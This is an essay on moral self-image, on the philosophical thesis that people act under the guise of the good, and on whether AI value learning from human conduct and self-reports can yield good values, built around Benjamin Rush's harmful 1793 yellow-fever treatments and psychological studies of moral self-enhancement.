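# Moral self-image, harm done in good conscience, and whether machines can learn values from people

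## The argument from good intentions to good machine values

Value learning is the attempt to build machines that work out what people value, mostly from what they do and say, instead of pursuing a goal that a programmer wrote down in advance. One reason for optimism about the project is the ordinary thought that most people mean well, so a machine that learns from them should pick up good values. That thought depends on several claims about people that are older than computers, and a medical case from 1793 illustrates them.

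### Benjamin Rush and the yellow fever

Yellow fever broke out in late July 1793 along the waterfront of Philadelphia, then the capital of the United States. The 1790 census had counted 28,522 people in the city, excluding the suburbs. At least 4,044 people died in about a hundred days, according to grave counts reported by North, a physician who has written on the epidemic. Thousands fled, including some of the city's doctors, but Benjamin Rush stayed. He was the best-known physician in the country and had signed the Declaration of Independence.

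Rush's first remedies failed. In *An account of the bilious remitting yellow fever*, published the following year, he listed Peruvian bark, wine, brandy, blisters and vinegar-soaked blankets. Three of thirteen patients recovered, and he suspected that they would have recovered sooner if he had left them alone. Edward Stevens, a doctor from St Croix, advised more bark and cold baths. Three out of four patients who had the baths died. Rush then reread a manuscript about a 1741 epidemic in Virginia. Its author recommended purging patients even when they had hardly any pulse. So Rush mixed calomel, a mercury compound, with jalap, a purgative root, and gave it every six hours until the bowels had emptied four or five times. Four of the first five patients recovered.

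Rush next turned to bleeding. He had just seen two patients die after others had bled them, apparently because of it, and he had heard of a third. He wrote that these deaths made him cautious but did not deter him. He began by drawing small quantities and was pleased with the results. On 10 September he thanked God in his notebook that he had lost none of the hundred patients he had visited or prescribed for that day, and he later wrote of the "sublime joy" he felt at his success. On 12 September he assured newspaper readers that, with early purging and bleeding, the fever was no more dangerous than measles or influenza. He went on to draw more blood. North quotes him as taking 70 or 80 ounces from many patients over five days, nearly half of the blood in an adult. Rush thought the average person held 25 pounds of blood, about twice the real amount.

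Nobody knows how many people the treatment killed. North cites a 1966 attempt by Chris Holmes to trace Rush's patients by name, which found a death rate of 46%. Yellow fever epidemics with modern data have killed between 10% and 60% of the people who fell ill, so Holmes's figure is as consistent with a useless treatment as with a harmful one. The physiology is stronger evidence against Rush. His purges often made the gut bleed, in a disease that already causes haemorrhage. Fried (2026), in *Yellow Fever Stalks the Founders*, points out that even today no treatment reliably targets the virus; carers keep patients hydrated and comfortable, and some recover. Rush's treatment instead drained fluid from his patients. Most likely it helped nobody and killed some people who would have lived. The hundred survivors of 10 September prove little, since the illness can last seven to ten days and some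 of them probably had something else.

Rush's sincerity is hard to doubt. He turned down extravagant fees, took his own cure when he caught yellow fever, and went on seeing patients after his sister and three of his apprentices died in the epidemic. Thomas (1969), in *Experiment Versus Authority*, judged him "utterly convinced" that he was helping, and compared him with James Lind, a naval surgeon. Lind did not know how to treat scurvy, so in 1747 he gave each of six pairs of sailors with the disease a different treatment and watched which pair recovered. Rush thought he already knew how to treat yellow fever, and testing his treatment does not seem to have occurred to him.

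The doctors on the other side meant well too. Adam Kuhn published a treatment of bark, wine and cold water, and Stevens published a similar one. Alexander Hamilton, the Secretary of the Treasury, recovered under Stevens's care and recommended the method to the College of Physicians from "motives of humanity and friendship". Rush called this a "well-meant letter" and feared that it would add to the deaths. Rush, at least, could see that someone trying to save lives might cause deaths.

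### The terms

Rush acted on the *apparent good*, which is what seems good to the person acting. It may differ from the *actual good*, which is what is good whether or not anyone thinks so. Philosophers disagree about what makes anything good, but we don't need to settle that here, since nobody in Philadelphia disputed that the patients were better off alive. Rush was right that his patients' survival was good, but wrong that bleeding them was a good way to achieve it. A person's apparent good usually includes both ends and means, and one can be sound while the other is badly wrong.

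*Moral self-image* is a person's own view of how morally good they are. Rush's seems to have been high. North quotes him describing himself as God's instrument in introducing the new remedies, and telling the citizens that he had opposed his colleagues only for the citizens' sake.

*Conduct* is what a person does, as an observer could record it, such as the doses Rush gave, the ounces of blood he drew, the visits he made and the fees he refused. A *self-report* is what a person states about their own motives, values or character, as Rush did in his letters to his wife, his notebook and his book. A record of Rush's conduct shows that he bled patients but not why. He gives his reasons in his self-reports, but he had a reputation to defend, which may have influenced what he wrote.

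Value learning can use what people do, what they say, or both. Inverse reinforcement learning, one family of methods, infers the goals that would explain a person's behaviour. A machine given only a list of what Rush did to each patient might conclude that he valued taking blood from sick people. If it also had his letters, it could infer more accurately that he wanted his patients to live and believed that losing blood would help them.

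### What "people believe they act for good" can mean

The sentence has at least three meanings, and if a writer switches between them without saying so, the argument can seem to prove more than it does.

The claim that people have good intentions can mean that they see some good in what they do. The thesis that this is true of every intentional action is called the guise of the good. The requirement is weak, because even pleasure or relief counts as a good. For example, an imaginary doctor left Philadelphia in August 1793 to save his own life. The whole way out of town, he believed he ought to turn back and thought himself a coward for driving on. He saw some good in leaving, since it could keep him alive, but he did not think it was right or think well of himself for doing it.

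A stronger meaning is that people think what they do is morally right. Suppose a woman promised her dying father that she would keep his library together. Nobody reads the books, and her children need the room. She keeps the promise because she thinks she must, though she can find no good in doing so. She takes no credit for it, since she regards herself as a selfish person who neglected him while he lived. Some philosophers would answer that doing the right thing is itself a good, so she does see some good in keeping the promise. If they are right, thinking an act right always includes seeing some good in it. Even then, a person can see some good in an act without thinking it right, as the doctor on the road shows.

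Rush's judgement of what was right could shift while his aim stayed the same. Within an hour of his sister's death on 1 October, he got into his carriage and spent the afternoon visiting patients. For the rest of his life he approved or disapproved of this, depending on whether he felt duty or grief more strongly. Presumably he saw the good in visiting the sick whichever mood he was in.

The remaining meaning is that people think they are good people, which is a claim about the person rather than the act. Suppose a father loses his temper and smashes his daughter's toy. He sees nothing good in it at the time, and he knows it is wrong. He still thinks he is a decent man because of how he has behaved on other days over the past ten years. A defender of the guise of the good will insist that smashing the toy must have appealed to him somehow, perhaps as relief. Even if that is true, he can condemn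 what he did and still think he is a good person.

### The argument

With those meanings apart, the hopeful thought about machines becomes an argument with three premises.

1. People generally act for what they take to be good, and think themselves good.
2. What they take to be good guides them closely enough for their conduct and self-reports to be evidence of it.
3. What they take to be good is near what is good, or would be if they corrected their errors.

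Therefore a machine that learns from people's conduct and self-reports acquires good values.

One doctor cannot confirm or refute a claim about people in general, but Rush's case helps clarify what each premise means. Every part of premise 1 is true of him. Premise 2 means, in his case, that someone with his case notes and letters could work out what he was trying to do. Premise 3 has a strong form and a weak one. The strong form, that what a person takes to be good is already near what is good, is true of Rush's goal but not of his methods. The weak form allows for correction. If Rush learned about the virus and the mosquitoes that carry it, and saw what happens to similar patients who are not bled, he might stop bleeding his own.

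"Corrected" has to mean more than "thought about harder". Rush settled on his purge after what he called mature deliberation, and after rereading the Virginia manuscript with great care. Discussion among experts did not correct him either. In September his colleague William Currie declared that Rush's method would be certain death in true yellow fever. By 2 October Currie was announcing that all the physicians then practising in the city agreed on bleeding and purging wherever inflammation was evident, in a notice that Rush reprinted with pleasure. Rush lacked the facts. *Reflective endorsement* is the term for what would remain after correction, namely what a person would approve of after learning the facts and thinking the matter through.

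The ambiguity of "act for good" matters most in the step from premise 1 to premise 3. If premise 1 says only that people see some good in what they do, it covers the doctor who fled and a thief who likes having money. Premise 3 must then claim that whatever attracts people, thieves included, is close to what is good. If premise 1 says that people do what they think is morally right, premise 3 can claim less, but premise 1 becomes a much stronger claim about how people behave. Anyone who defends premise 1 in the weaker sense and then relies on the stronger one leaves a gap in the argument.

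### What the machine might learn

"Good values" in the conclusion is also ambiguous. Designers could aim a learning machine at what people want, what they endorse, or what is good, and each aim depends on different premises.

What people want is whatever moves them now, whether or not they approve of it. Rush wanted his patients to live, and he also wanted calomel, jalap and more people who could bleed patients. A machine that had learned his wants perfectly and served them would have found him more people to do the bleeding. To hit this target, designers need only a version of premise 2 with "want" in place of "take to be good". On this version, wants must guide behaviour and speech closely enough to show up in them. Designers do not need premise 1, because a machine can learn what a thief wants whether or not the thief sees anything good in stealing. They do not need premise 3 either, because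 the target does not require the wants to be good.

A machine could instead learn what people would endorse on reflection. In Rush's case, it should learn what he would have approved of had he known what yellow fever is, which is probably water, rest and no lancet. This requires premise 2 as it stands. It also requires the part of premise 1 about acting for what one takes to be good, at least where conduct is the evidence. If people mostly acted against their own judgement, as the fleeing doctor did, a machine watching them would learn what they disapprove of. A further assumption, not included in the three premises, is that somebody can work out from the person as they are what they would approve of if they were better informed. Premise 3 is still unnecessary, because a reflective endorsement can be sincere and well informed but wrong.

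Another of Rush's mistakes shows how that could happen. He had read that Black people could not catch yellow fever. According to Fried, he wrote in September to Richard Allen and Absalom Jones, Black clergymen who were founding a church in the city, suggesting that this immunity might oblige them to nurse the sick. Their community did nurse the sick, and buried the dead. By the end of the month Rush could see Black Philadelphians, including Allen, falling ill everywhere, and he gave up the belief. But his letter also contained a moral judgement, that people who run less risk than their neighbours may owe those neighbours dangerous work. Discoveries about immunity cannot settle whether that is true. Rush might have thought it over knowing all the facts and still held it, and a machine that had learned what he endorsed on reflection would then hold it too, whether or not it is true.

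A machine can therefore learn what is good from people only if all three premises are true. If the strong form of premise 3 is true, the machine can copy people's current beliefs about what is good largely unchanged. If only the weak form is true, somebody or the machine itself must also correct those beliefs, which involves an extra assumption, and what people approve of after the correction must be close to what is good.

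## Whether every action aims at something that seems good

If the guise of the good is true, even murderers see some good in what they do. The first half of premise 1, that people act for what they take to be good, would then hold in its weakest sense. Philosophers have defended the thesis since Plato, but many have attacked it since the late 1970s.

### From Plato to Anscombe

In Plato's *Meno*, Meno tells Socrates that some people want bad things while knowing that they are bad. Socrates asks whether these people expect the bad things to benefit or harm them. He argues that those who expect a benefit want something good and have misjudged what will bring it. Those who expect harm must also expect misery, and nobody wants to be miserable, so nobody knowingly wants bad things. Schmid (2017), in *The Guise of the Bad in Augustine's Pear Theft*, finds this somewhat dubious as a claim about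 human psychology. The argument also covers only things that are bad for the person who wants them. Meno could have asked about a man who wants something bad to happen to his neighbour.

In the *Gorgias*, Socrates compares a tyrant who kills a rival to a patient who swallows bitter medicine. The patient puts up with the medicine because he wants health, and the tyrant kills because he thinks he will be better off. If the killing in fact leaves him worse off, Socrates argues, the tyrant has done what seemed best to him but not what he wanted. On this view, all wrongdoing is a kind of mistake, and nobody does wrong willingly.

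In book 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks whether people wish for what is good or for what seems good to them. If they can wish only for what is good, then someone who chooses badly did not wish for what he wished for, which is absurd. If they wish for whatever seems good, then nothing is by nature the proper object of wish, because different and even opposite things seem good to different people. He answers that the good is the proper object of wish, but each person wishes for what seems good to them. For a good person the two coincide. Most people go wrong, he thought, because pleasure seems good to them when it is not.

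Thomas Aquinas wrote in the thirteenth century that whatever people will, they will *sub ratione boni*, or "under the guise of the good," the phrase that gives the thesis its modern name. Elizabeth Anscombe revived the idea in *Intention* (1957). She proposed that an act is intentional when the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense that asks for the person's reason. A questioner can go on asking "What do you want that for?" until the answer describes something desirable. In the handbook chapter *The Guise of the Good*, Tenenbaum imagines someone pumping water who says they want it to flow a mile further south, which explains very little. If they add that it will reach children who have no clean water, nobody needs to ask what is good about that.

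Anscombe's best-known examples are of people who cannot say what is good about what they want or do. One man wants a saucer of mud, but not for any purpose. Another has spread all the green books in his house on the roof, for no particular reason. She thought we fail to understand these people because we cannot find what they see in these things. In the encyclopedia entry *Guise of the Good*, Tenenbaum (2013) concedes that a critic can insist such wants are odd but perfectly possible.

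### Raz's argument

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law and ethics, tried to show why the examples come out as they do. Raz (2008), in *On the Guise of the Good*, starts from three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who act intentionally act for reasons, as they see them.
2. What they intend identifies central features of those reasons.
3. Reasons for an action are facts that give the action some value.
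4. Therefore people who act intentionally do so in, and because of, a belief that there is some good in the action.

Suppose Ben jumps because it is the only way to save his life. We can identify his reason from his intention, which is to save his life by jumping. Now suppose he knew that people would seize him as soon as he landed, torture him and kill him. Jumping would still save him for the moment, but he would no longer see any reason to do it. Raz concludes that Ben treats survival as a reason to jump only because he thinks that, in his actual circumstances, surviving would be worth something.

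A person can believe the conclusion without having it in mind at the time. Raz believed that his mother was thirty when he was born, though he had not thought about it for some twenty years. The person also doesn't need the philosopher's concept of good, which is wider than the ordinary one and includes whatever is enjoyable, helpful, attractive or required by duty. A miner who votes to keep a doomed colliery open insists that there is no hope, "Just principles", but he sees some good, in the wide sense, in sticking to his principles.

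In one example, a grown man in the bath slaps the water and announces that he is a fish. He is puzzled by the suggestion that this has any value. Raz still attributes to him the belief that it does, partly on the basis of the thesis that every action aims at something that seems good. Raz defends this seemingly circular inference by pointing out that when a man believes his brother is a bachelor, we also infer that he believes his brother is unmarried. He adds that the attributed belief must be plausible (here, that play is fun) and that there must be no rival explanation of the act.

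### Acts without reasons

In a 1991 paper, Rosalind Hursthouse attacked the premise that people who act intentionally act for reasons. She described "arational actions", which people do on purpose but only because they are in the grip of an emotion. Scarantino and Nielsen, in *Voodoo dolls and angry lions*, mention kicking a table out of anger and gouging the eyes out of someone's picture. A defender of the premise could look for a purpose in each case, such as giving one's anger an outward form. Bennett (2021), in *The problem of expressive action*, describes an obstacle to this defense, the Wrong Explanation Challenge. According to this challenge, if a man kicked the table because he was furious, it is a mistake to explain the kick by citing some purpose of his.

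Raz accepts that people can kick things in anger, stroke their hair while thinking, or, in the case of a kleptomaniac, steal a tin of pickled gherkins from a supermarket, without seeing any good in doing so. He therefore narrows the thesis to acts done with an *independent intention*, meaning one that people could have while doing something else, as someone eating lunch can intend to fly to New York next week. He denies that the exceptions weaken the thesis much, because something in each case also makes the act less than fully intentional. Anger reduces control, people pay little attention to idle movements, and the kleptomaniac's illness has imposed her goal on her.

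This works well for the gherkins, but less well for someone who takes down a photograph, finds the scissors and carefully cuts out the eyes, because that takes control and attention. The concession also matters for any claim about people in general, since people do a good deal of harm in anger.

Raz has to amend the same premise for another case, in which Ignatius puts a bomb on a passenger flight to destroy incriminating documents. Ignatius is certain that everyone on board will die, but he would have been just as happy if no one had been on the plane. Raz holds that Ignatius kills these people intentionally, even though he may see no reason to kill them, because he sees a reason to destroy the documents and knows that doing so will kill the passengers. A person can therefore satisfy the thesis while seeing nothing good in the harm.

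### Seeing the good without pursuing it

Michael Stocker objected in 1979 that a depressed person may judge many things good and have no motivation to pursue any of them. His case counts against the claim that whatever seems good to people moves them. Philosophers often list it as a counterexample, but it contradicts none of Raz's premises, because Raz argues for the converse, that people who act see some good in what they do. Some philosophers hold both claims, and Tenenbaum calls the combination the more radical version of the thesis.

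Depressed people may still want the good they see. *Depression and the Good* (2023), on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, is a first-person account of lying in bed desperately wanting to get up, and feeling as unable to do so as if handcuffed to the bedposts. This is only one person's account, and others may lose the desire as well as the ability to act on it. But in either case, an onlooker who concluded that the person saw no good in getting up would be mistaken. Stocker's case is a problem for premise 2, since what seems good to a depressed person may not show in their conduct.

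### Reasons without value

In *The Guise of the Good*, Velleman (1992) argues that people can want something without judging it good. He complains that philosophers' theories assume every agent is earnest, "a square", and he wants room for people who are "disaffected, refractory, silly, satanic, or punk". Someone who wants to know the time treats "I know the time" as something to be made true, but need not judge that knowing the time would be good. Young children want things long before they have any idea that something can be worth wanting, and adults teach them the idea by disciplining wants they already have.

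One reply is that desire resembles perception more than judgement. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of the same length look unequal even to someone who has measured them. Tenenbaum suggests that, similarly, to want something is for it to look good to us, whatever we believe about it. This would cover children, as well as Gary Watson's squash player, who is losing badly and wants to smash his racket into his opponent's face, though he sees no value in doing so.

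In this reply, "looks good to him" may mean only "he feels like doing it", which would make the thesis true by definition and uninformative. But if "good" means something definite, such as pleasure or knowledge, the thesis is plainly false, since people act for other things. Tenenbaum thinks there is a position in between, on which the idea of the good constrains how people reason about what to do without specifying any particular good. Raz's work suggests what that might look like. Someone who sees good in an act can weigh it against the act's drawbacks, and may reconsider on learning of a new one.

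Velleman's point about desire does not refute Raz, who bases his argument on reasons rather than desire. The two are closer on reasons than they seem. Kirwin notes in *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action* that Velleman ultimately grants that people who act for reasons must care about doing what makes sense. Velleman denies only that what makes sense must seem good, because it may make sense to someone in despair to do what is bad. The philosopher Alex Gregory calls this kind of view the guise of reasons.

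Kieran Setiya denies that someone who acts for a reason must see anything at all in the action's favour. He distinguishes a reason that counts in favour of an act from the reason for which somebody does it. Everyone agrees that another person's reason for acting may not count in favour of the act, since people often act for bad reasons. Setiya asks why a man could not say the same of his own reason. In his example, a man runs out of a burning house while his family is trapped inside. When challenged, the man agrees that in these circumstances the danger does nothing to justify running away, but insists that it is the reason he is running. Another of Setiya's characters smokes a whole packet of cigarettes on the night he gives up, because he won't be able to smoke tomorrow. He knows that this doesn't justify smoking them and that he won't even enjoy them.

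Tenenbaum replies that two statements can both be true of a person even if that person cannot believe both. It may be raining while I don't believe that it is, but I cannot sensibly think "it is raining and I don't believe it". Raz replies that a person's reason must explain why they decided to act when they could have resisted. If Jill kills her uncle, jealousy or a rush of blood to the head might explain how the killing came about, but either might equally explain an accident. Her desire to inherit explains why she decided to kill him.

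Raz is less convincing on his own hardest case. Jamie knows that the sight of an accident outside will sicken him and that he cannot help the injured. He goes to the window and looks anyway, but denies that there is anything good in looking. Raz answers that looking relieves the tension of wondering and probably gives Jamie some satisfaction that he would rather not admit to. That may be true, but if a defender can attribute every sincere denial to a lack of self-honesty, no denial could count against the thesis.

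Kirwin prefers to take such people at their word. On her account, the man outside the burning house acts intentionally and sees no good in what he does, but he is alienated from his own action and describes it almost as a bystander would. Anyone listening will want to ask him again why he is running, and he can only repeat himself. Kirwin thinks intentional action aims at an apparent good when nothing has gone wrong with it. That seems the most defensible version of the thesis, though it covers most deliberate actions rather than all of them.

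### Doing wrong because it is wrong

Augustine, the fourth-century theologian, worried that a person might do wrong for its own sake, which is worse than acting without seeing any good in the act. In the *Confessions*, he recounts how he and some friends stripped a neighbour's pear tree one night in his sixteenth year. The pears neither looked nor tasted tempting, and he had better ones at home. The boys barely tasted them before throwing them to the pigs. He wrote that he could find no motive for his wickedness except wickedness itself.

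Augustine was not satisfied with that, because he also believed that crimes have motives. A murderer wants a man's wife or property, fears a loss, or wants revenge, and nobody would believe that he killed just for the sake of killing. Augustine found two things that might have attracted the boys to the theft. By breaking a rule and getting away with it, he could feel something like God's unlimited freedom. He was also with friends, among whom he was ashamed of not being shameless. Aquinas thought this rescued the thesis. On his reading, Augustine stole in order to behave as his companions did, to experience something, or to break the rules.

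Schmid objects that the two motives conflict, since a boy bent on proving his independence should not care what a gang thinks of him. Schmid himself treats the theft as a joint act, and leaves open, to some extent, that the boys did it because it was bad. The conflict may be less severe than he supposes, because teenagers often defy one set of people to impress another. In any case, freedom and friendship are both goods in Raz's wide sense, and if either moved Augustine, he is no exception to the thesis.

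Milton's Satan seems to declare himself an exception when he says "Evil be thou my good" in *Paradise Lost*. Anscombe asked what the good of its being evil would be, and answered for Satan that he condemns goodness as slavish and inglorious, and keeps his liberty intact by choosing evil. Velleman calls this "a rather sappy Satan", who still loves good things such as liberty and glory. Velleman wants a theory that allows for a Satan who opposes everything good.

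Raz (2016), in *The Guise of the Bad*, considers whether anyone can do something because it is bad. A person who claims to do so usually enjoys hurting the victim or wants to shock people, and so sees some good in the act. Raz then imagines a "Luciferian", who knows that the badness of an act cannot count in its favour and tries to make it count, in defiance of the limits of thought. If he comes to believe that the badness is a reason, his belief is irrational, but he acts on it and the thesis has an exception. He may instead have deceived himself, acting out of defiance while the supposed reason hides this from him, in which case the thesis survives. Raz does not rule out either description. Such characters must be rare outside literature, but a few would be enough to refute a universal thesis, though not a claim about people in general.

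### How little follows

Even if the thesis were true without exception, it would give us almost no reason to think well of people. A torturer may want the names of his prisoner's friends, his pay, and his superior's approval. Any one of these aims, or enjoyment of the torture itself, is enough for him to see some good in what he is doing. He can still satisfy the thesis if he thinks that torture is wrong, or if, like Ignatius, he regards the pain as a mere by-product and sees no good in it.

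Tenenbaum and Raz both defend the thesis that every action aims at something that seems good. Tenenbaum stresses that it does not concern moral goodness, so a psychopath who is indifferent to morality is not a counterexample. Raz writes that it "does not express optimism about human nature", and that it fits Hitler more straightforwardly than the neighbourhood grocer. He also describes Brian, who is kicking a man in the street because the man is a foreigner. Asked why that is a reason, Brian says that it just is. Raz considers Brian an ordinary case because, although there is no value at all in what he is doing, he treats the man's foreignness as a reason for it and can weigh that reason against other considerations.

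Premise 1 is therefore close to true in its weakest sense, but the thesis lends no support to the stronger ones.

### Three ways from an apparent good to harm

If people nearly always see some good in what they do, the harm they do needs another explanation. Sometimes they are wrong about the facts, as Rush was about bleeding, and have no reason to go on once they learn the truth. But a mistake of fact is not always what makes an act harmful. If Jill's uncle changed his will the week before she killed him, she was wrong about the money, but she would have harmed him just as much if she had been right. Motives can also produce the false belief. In another of Raz's examples, someone wants revenge for an accidental injury and so comes to believe that the other person caused it on purpose.

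Other people have the facts right enough but a false view of what matters. Jill, for example, values a fortune above her uncle's life. A false view of what matters can be hard to tell from an error of fact. Raz considers a racist who says that keeping races apart prevents strife, which is a factual claim that evidence counts against. Another racist says that racial purity matters in itself, whatever its effects, so evidence about strife gives him no reason to change his mind. The same man may make both claims, and fall back on the second when he loses an argument about the first.

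A person can also be right about the facts and about what matters, and still choose the lesser good. Philosophers call this weakness of will, or *akrasia*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* describes it as acting freely and intentionally against one's judgement of which option is better overall. Weakness of will is compatible with the guise of the good, because a smoker who thinks he shouldn't light another cigarette still sees some good in satisfying the craving.

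Socrates denied that people ever knowingly act against what they think best. In the *Protagoras* he takes on the common opinion that they do so because pleasure overcomes them. He first gets agreement that "good" means pleasure and "bad" means pain, counted over the long run. The common opinion then becomes that people do what they know to be bad because good overcomes them, which is ridiculous. Socrates argues that they actually accept a larger pain for a smaller pleasure because the pleasure is near and looks bigger than it is, as nearby objects do. He concludes that they have measured badly and need a better method of measuring pleasures and pains.

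Socrates' argument depends on there being only one kind of good. If pleasure and health are different goods, a smoker can measure both correctly and still be drawn to the one he ranks lower. Socrates also assumes that people want things in proportion to how good they judge them to be. Donald Davidson, an American philosopher of action, found that assumption hard to give up but did not want to deny that weakness of will exists. He proposed that a person can judge one option better in light of everything they have considered, yet irrationally form an unqualified judgement in favour of the other and act on it.

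If Socrates was right, the imaginary doctor who fled Philadelphia misjudged how much his own safety mattered, and a good argument could have persuaded him to go back. The doctor thought he was weak-willed, in which case he already believed the argument's conclusion and would have learned nothing from it.

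## How good people think they are

Part of Premise 1 is that people think they are good. The woman who kept her father's library together is an exception, since she thinks she is selfish, but her case is invented and doesn't show how many people are like her. Psychologists have surveyed large numbers of people, and most think well of their own morality.

### Where people draw the line

*Absolute Moral Perceptions of the Self and Others* (Vaz, Mata and Critcher, 2026) describes five studies in which people reported how often they do everyday things such as returning excess change to a cashier, helping a stranger pick up dropped belongings, or making fun of someone in front of others. They also gave a "moral threshold", the frequency at which behaviour stops being immoral and starts being moral. For example, someone might say that a moral person returns excess change at least 60% of the time.

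In the first study, some undergraduates estimated their own behaviour, others estimated that of their fellow participants, and a third group set the threshold. The researchers repeated this with 218 Americans. Those who rated themselves said they did the good things 74% of the time and the bad things 24%. Those who rated the other participants guessed 52% and 42%. The third group set the threshold at 63% for good behaviour and 41% for bad.

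In the second study, each person described their own behaviour and also set the threshold, so they could fall short of their own standard. About 70% of their judgements about themselves were on the moral side of that threshold, and 25% were on the wrong side. Each person also judged either a single stranger or a group. When people judged one other participant and had some information about that person, 65% of the judgements were on the moral side. The figure was 58% when they knew only an ID number, 46% for the other participants as a group, and 39% for people in society.

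A person picked at random from a group is, on average, as good as the group, so the kinder judgements of strangers and the harsher judgements of groups cannot both be right. Differences in confidence did not explain the pattern. In the last two studies, people expected to feel worse about being too cynical about one person than about a group, and Vaz and colleagues showed experimentally that this expectation makes people's estimates more generous. The evidence that people have a low opinion of groups is weaker than the evidence that they think well of themselves. In the American sample, the low opinion of groups appeared clearly in only one of four sets of questions, while people rated themselves above the threshold in all four.

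Psychologists had known for decades that people rate themselves above others, but this comparison cannot show whether people think they are good. A pickpocket who never robs the old may believe he is better than most pickpockets but still a bad man. A monk may consider himself good even if he thinks he is the least patient man in his monastery. Asking people for the threshold where good behaviour begins, as well as where they stand, distinguishes these cases.

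The line was rather low, though. In the second study, people on average set the threshold for trying to return a lost item worth $20 or more at 53% of the time, but said that ideally one would do so 75% of the time. For lying on tax returns, the average threshold was 39%. Probably few people think someone who cheats on every third return is morally fine. Answers varied widely, and some participants may have been confused by the question, which would pull the averages towards the middle. Still, a person can clear this threshold, and so be decent enough by their own standard, while falling well short of what they think they ought to do.

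### Better than average

Most of the older evidence concerns the better-than-average effect. In *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation*, Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019) combined 291 samples totalling more than 950,000 people. On average, people rated themselves above their typical peer, and the average gap between the two ratings was 0.78 times the standard deviation of the gaps. If those gaps follow a bell curve, about 78% of people put themselves above the typical peer. The figure covers abilities and all kinds of traits, and the effect was larger for traits. In the manuscript, Zell and colleagues report little evidence of publication bias, journals' tendency to favour positive results, but in the published version they identify parts of the literature where it may be a greater concern.

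Researchers measure the effect by asking people to compare themselves with the average person, to rate themselves and the average person separately, to say whether they are above or below average, or to estimate what percentage of others they equal or surpass. In a survey of a million American students who took a college entrance test in the 1970s, 85% said they were above average at getting along with others. At the University of Nebraska, 94% of the teaching staff thought they were above-average teachers.

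Most people can be better than average if a few are much worse. Suppose nine people tell one lie a week and a tenth tells 31. The average is four lies, and nine of the ten are more honest than that. Only half of a group can be above the median, so the percentage question gives the clearest evidence of error. Zell and colleagues found support for the effect with all four methods, but it was larger when people compared themselves directly with others than when they rated themselves and others separately.

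### How much of the self-praise is defensible

People also know themselves better than they know the average person. Someone who is unsure about others can reasonably give them a middling score, so a gap between that score and their own need not come from vanity. In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, Tappin and McKay (2016) tried to separate the defensible part of this gap from the rest.

The researchers recruited 308 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept 270 for the main analysis. Each person rated themselves and the average person on 30 traits, using a scale from 1 to 7, and also rated how desirable each trait was. Ten traits concerned morality, ten competence (which the paper calls agency) and ten sociability. Half the traits in each group were desirable and half were undesirable. For "honest", the mean rating was 5.93 for themselves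 and 4.44 for the average person. For "trustworthy" the means were 6.10 and 4.30, and for "prejudiced" they were 2.12 and 3.78.

The method starts from the fact that a person's own traits are evidence about other people's. How good the evidence is depends on how much people resemble each other. Tappin and McKay measured this by checking how closely each participant's self-ratings followed the average of everyone's self-ratings. The resulting coefficient was 0.85 for morality, 0.73 for competence and 0.52 for sociability. A sensible guesser who knew only their own rating would then estimate the average person as follows:

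estimate = coefficient × own rating + a constant

For morality, the constant was 0.61. Someone who rates their own honesty at 5.93 should therefore rate the average person at about 5.65, but participants gave a rating of only 4.44. For sociability, the constant was 1.77. Participants rated their own warmth at 5.13, so the formula gives 4.44 for the average person, close to their actual rating of 4.48. They thought they were warmer than average, but by no more than was justified by their uncertainty about others.

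For the full analysis, Tappin and McKay measured how steeply ratings rise with desirability. A steep slope means that someone claims the good traits and denies the bad ones. Tappin and McKay divided the slope for the average person by the coefficient to find how steep the self-ratings could be if people had judged others sensibly from themselves, and they counted anything steeper as indefensible.

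| Traits | Slope for the average person | Defensible slope for oneself | Actual slope for oneself | Indefensible part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Competence | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Sociability | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.56 | −0.01 |

(The last column differs slightly from a plain subtraction in one row because of rounding.) For morality, more than nine-tenths of the gap between self and others could not be justified. Of the 270 people, 243 (90%) irrationally inflated their moral qualities, or "virtually all individuals" in the abstract's words. The share was 81% for competence and 50% for sociability, and 50% is what we would expect if people erred in either direction equally often.

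People's belief that they are better than others was least justified for morality, because nearly everyone rated themselves as highly moral. When self-ratings are so similar, each person has good reason to think that others are much like them, but participants generalised from themselves no more for morality than for competence, and less than for sociability. This may be partly because people define "honest" differently. One person may count white lies as dishonest and another may not, so both can be honest by their own definitions. Tappin and McKay object that people use this flexibility when judging themselves but don't extend it to others.

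The result does not show which rating is wrong, because the benchmark is other people's self-ratings. Everyone may be exaggerating their own honesty, in which case the average person may really deserve the 4.44, or most people may be as honest as they claim and too cynical about others. Tappin and McKay present the result as self-inflation, but they acknowledge that cynicism can be useful, since trusting a cheat may do more harm than doubting an honest person. Either way, people rated themselves highly. Their average was 5.93 with a standard deviation of 1.06, so at most about 12% can have rated their own honesty below the midpoint of the scale, however the scores were spread.

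### Prisoners

Sedikides, Meek and colleagues (2014), in *Behind bars but above the bar*, tested whether people claim to be better than average only because most of them are. They surveyed people who were probably not better than average, inmates aged 18 to 34 at a prison in south-east England, most of them serving sentences for violence or robbery. Jarrett (2014), in *Jailed criminals think they are kinder, more trustworthy and honest*, gives the sample as 85, but Pacific Standard's *Sure, I'm Behind Bars, But I'm Still Morally Superior to You* gives it as 79. Colorado Probation's summary for probation officers, also titled *Behind bars but above the bar*, gives 85 and adds that a few prisoners did not rate every trait, which may explain the difference.

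The prisoners used a five-point scale to compare themselves with the average prisoner, and then with the average member of the community, on nine traits: moral, kind to others, trustworthy, honest, dependable, compassionate, generous, law-abiding and self-controlled. They rated themselves above the average prisoner on every trait, and above the average member of the community on every trait except law-abidingness, on which they rated themselves as equal. The seriousness of their crimes made no difference to the results.

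The argument depends on prisoners being below average on these traits. They are almost certainly less law-abiding than average, but it is less certain that they are less kind. Clark et al. (2015) provide some indirect support. They had 83 offenders under supervision in the community and 41 other people play games in which they decided how far to cooperate with a stranger. The offenders made lower offers and invested less in the other player. However, the offenders were not in prison, and their choices may reflect caution with money rather than unkindness.

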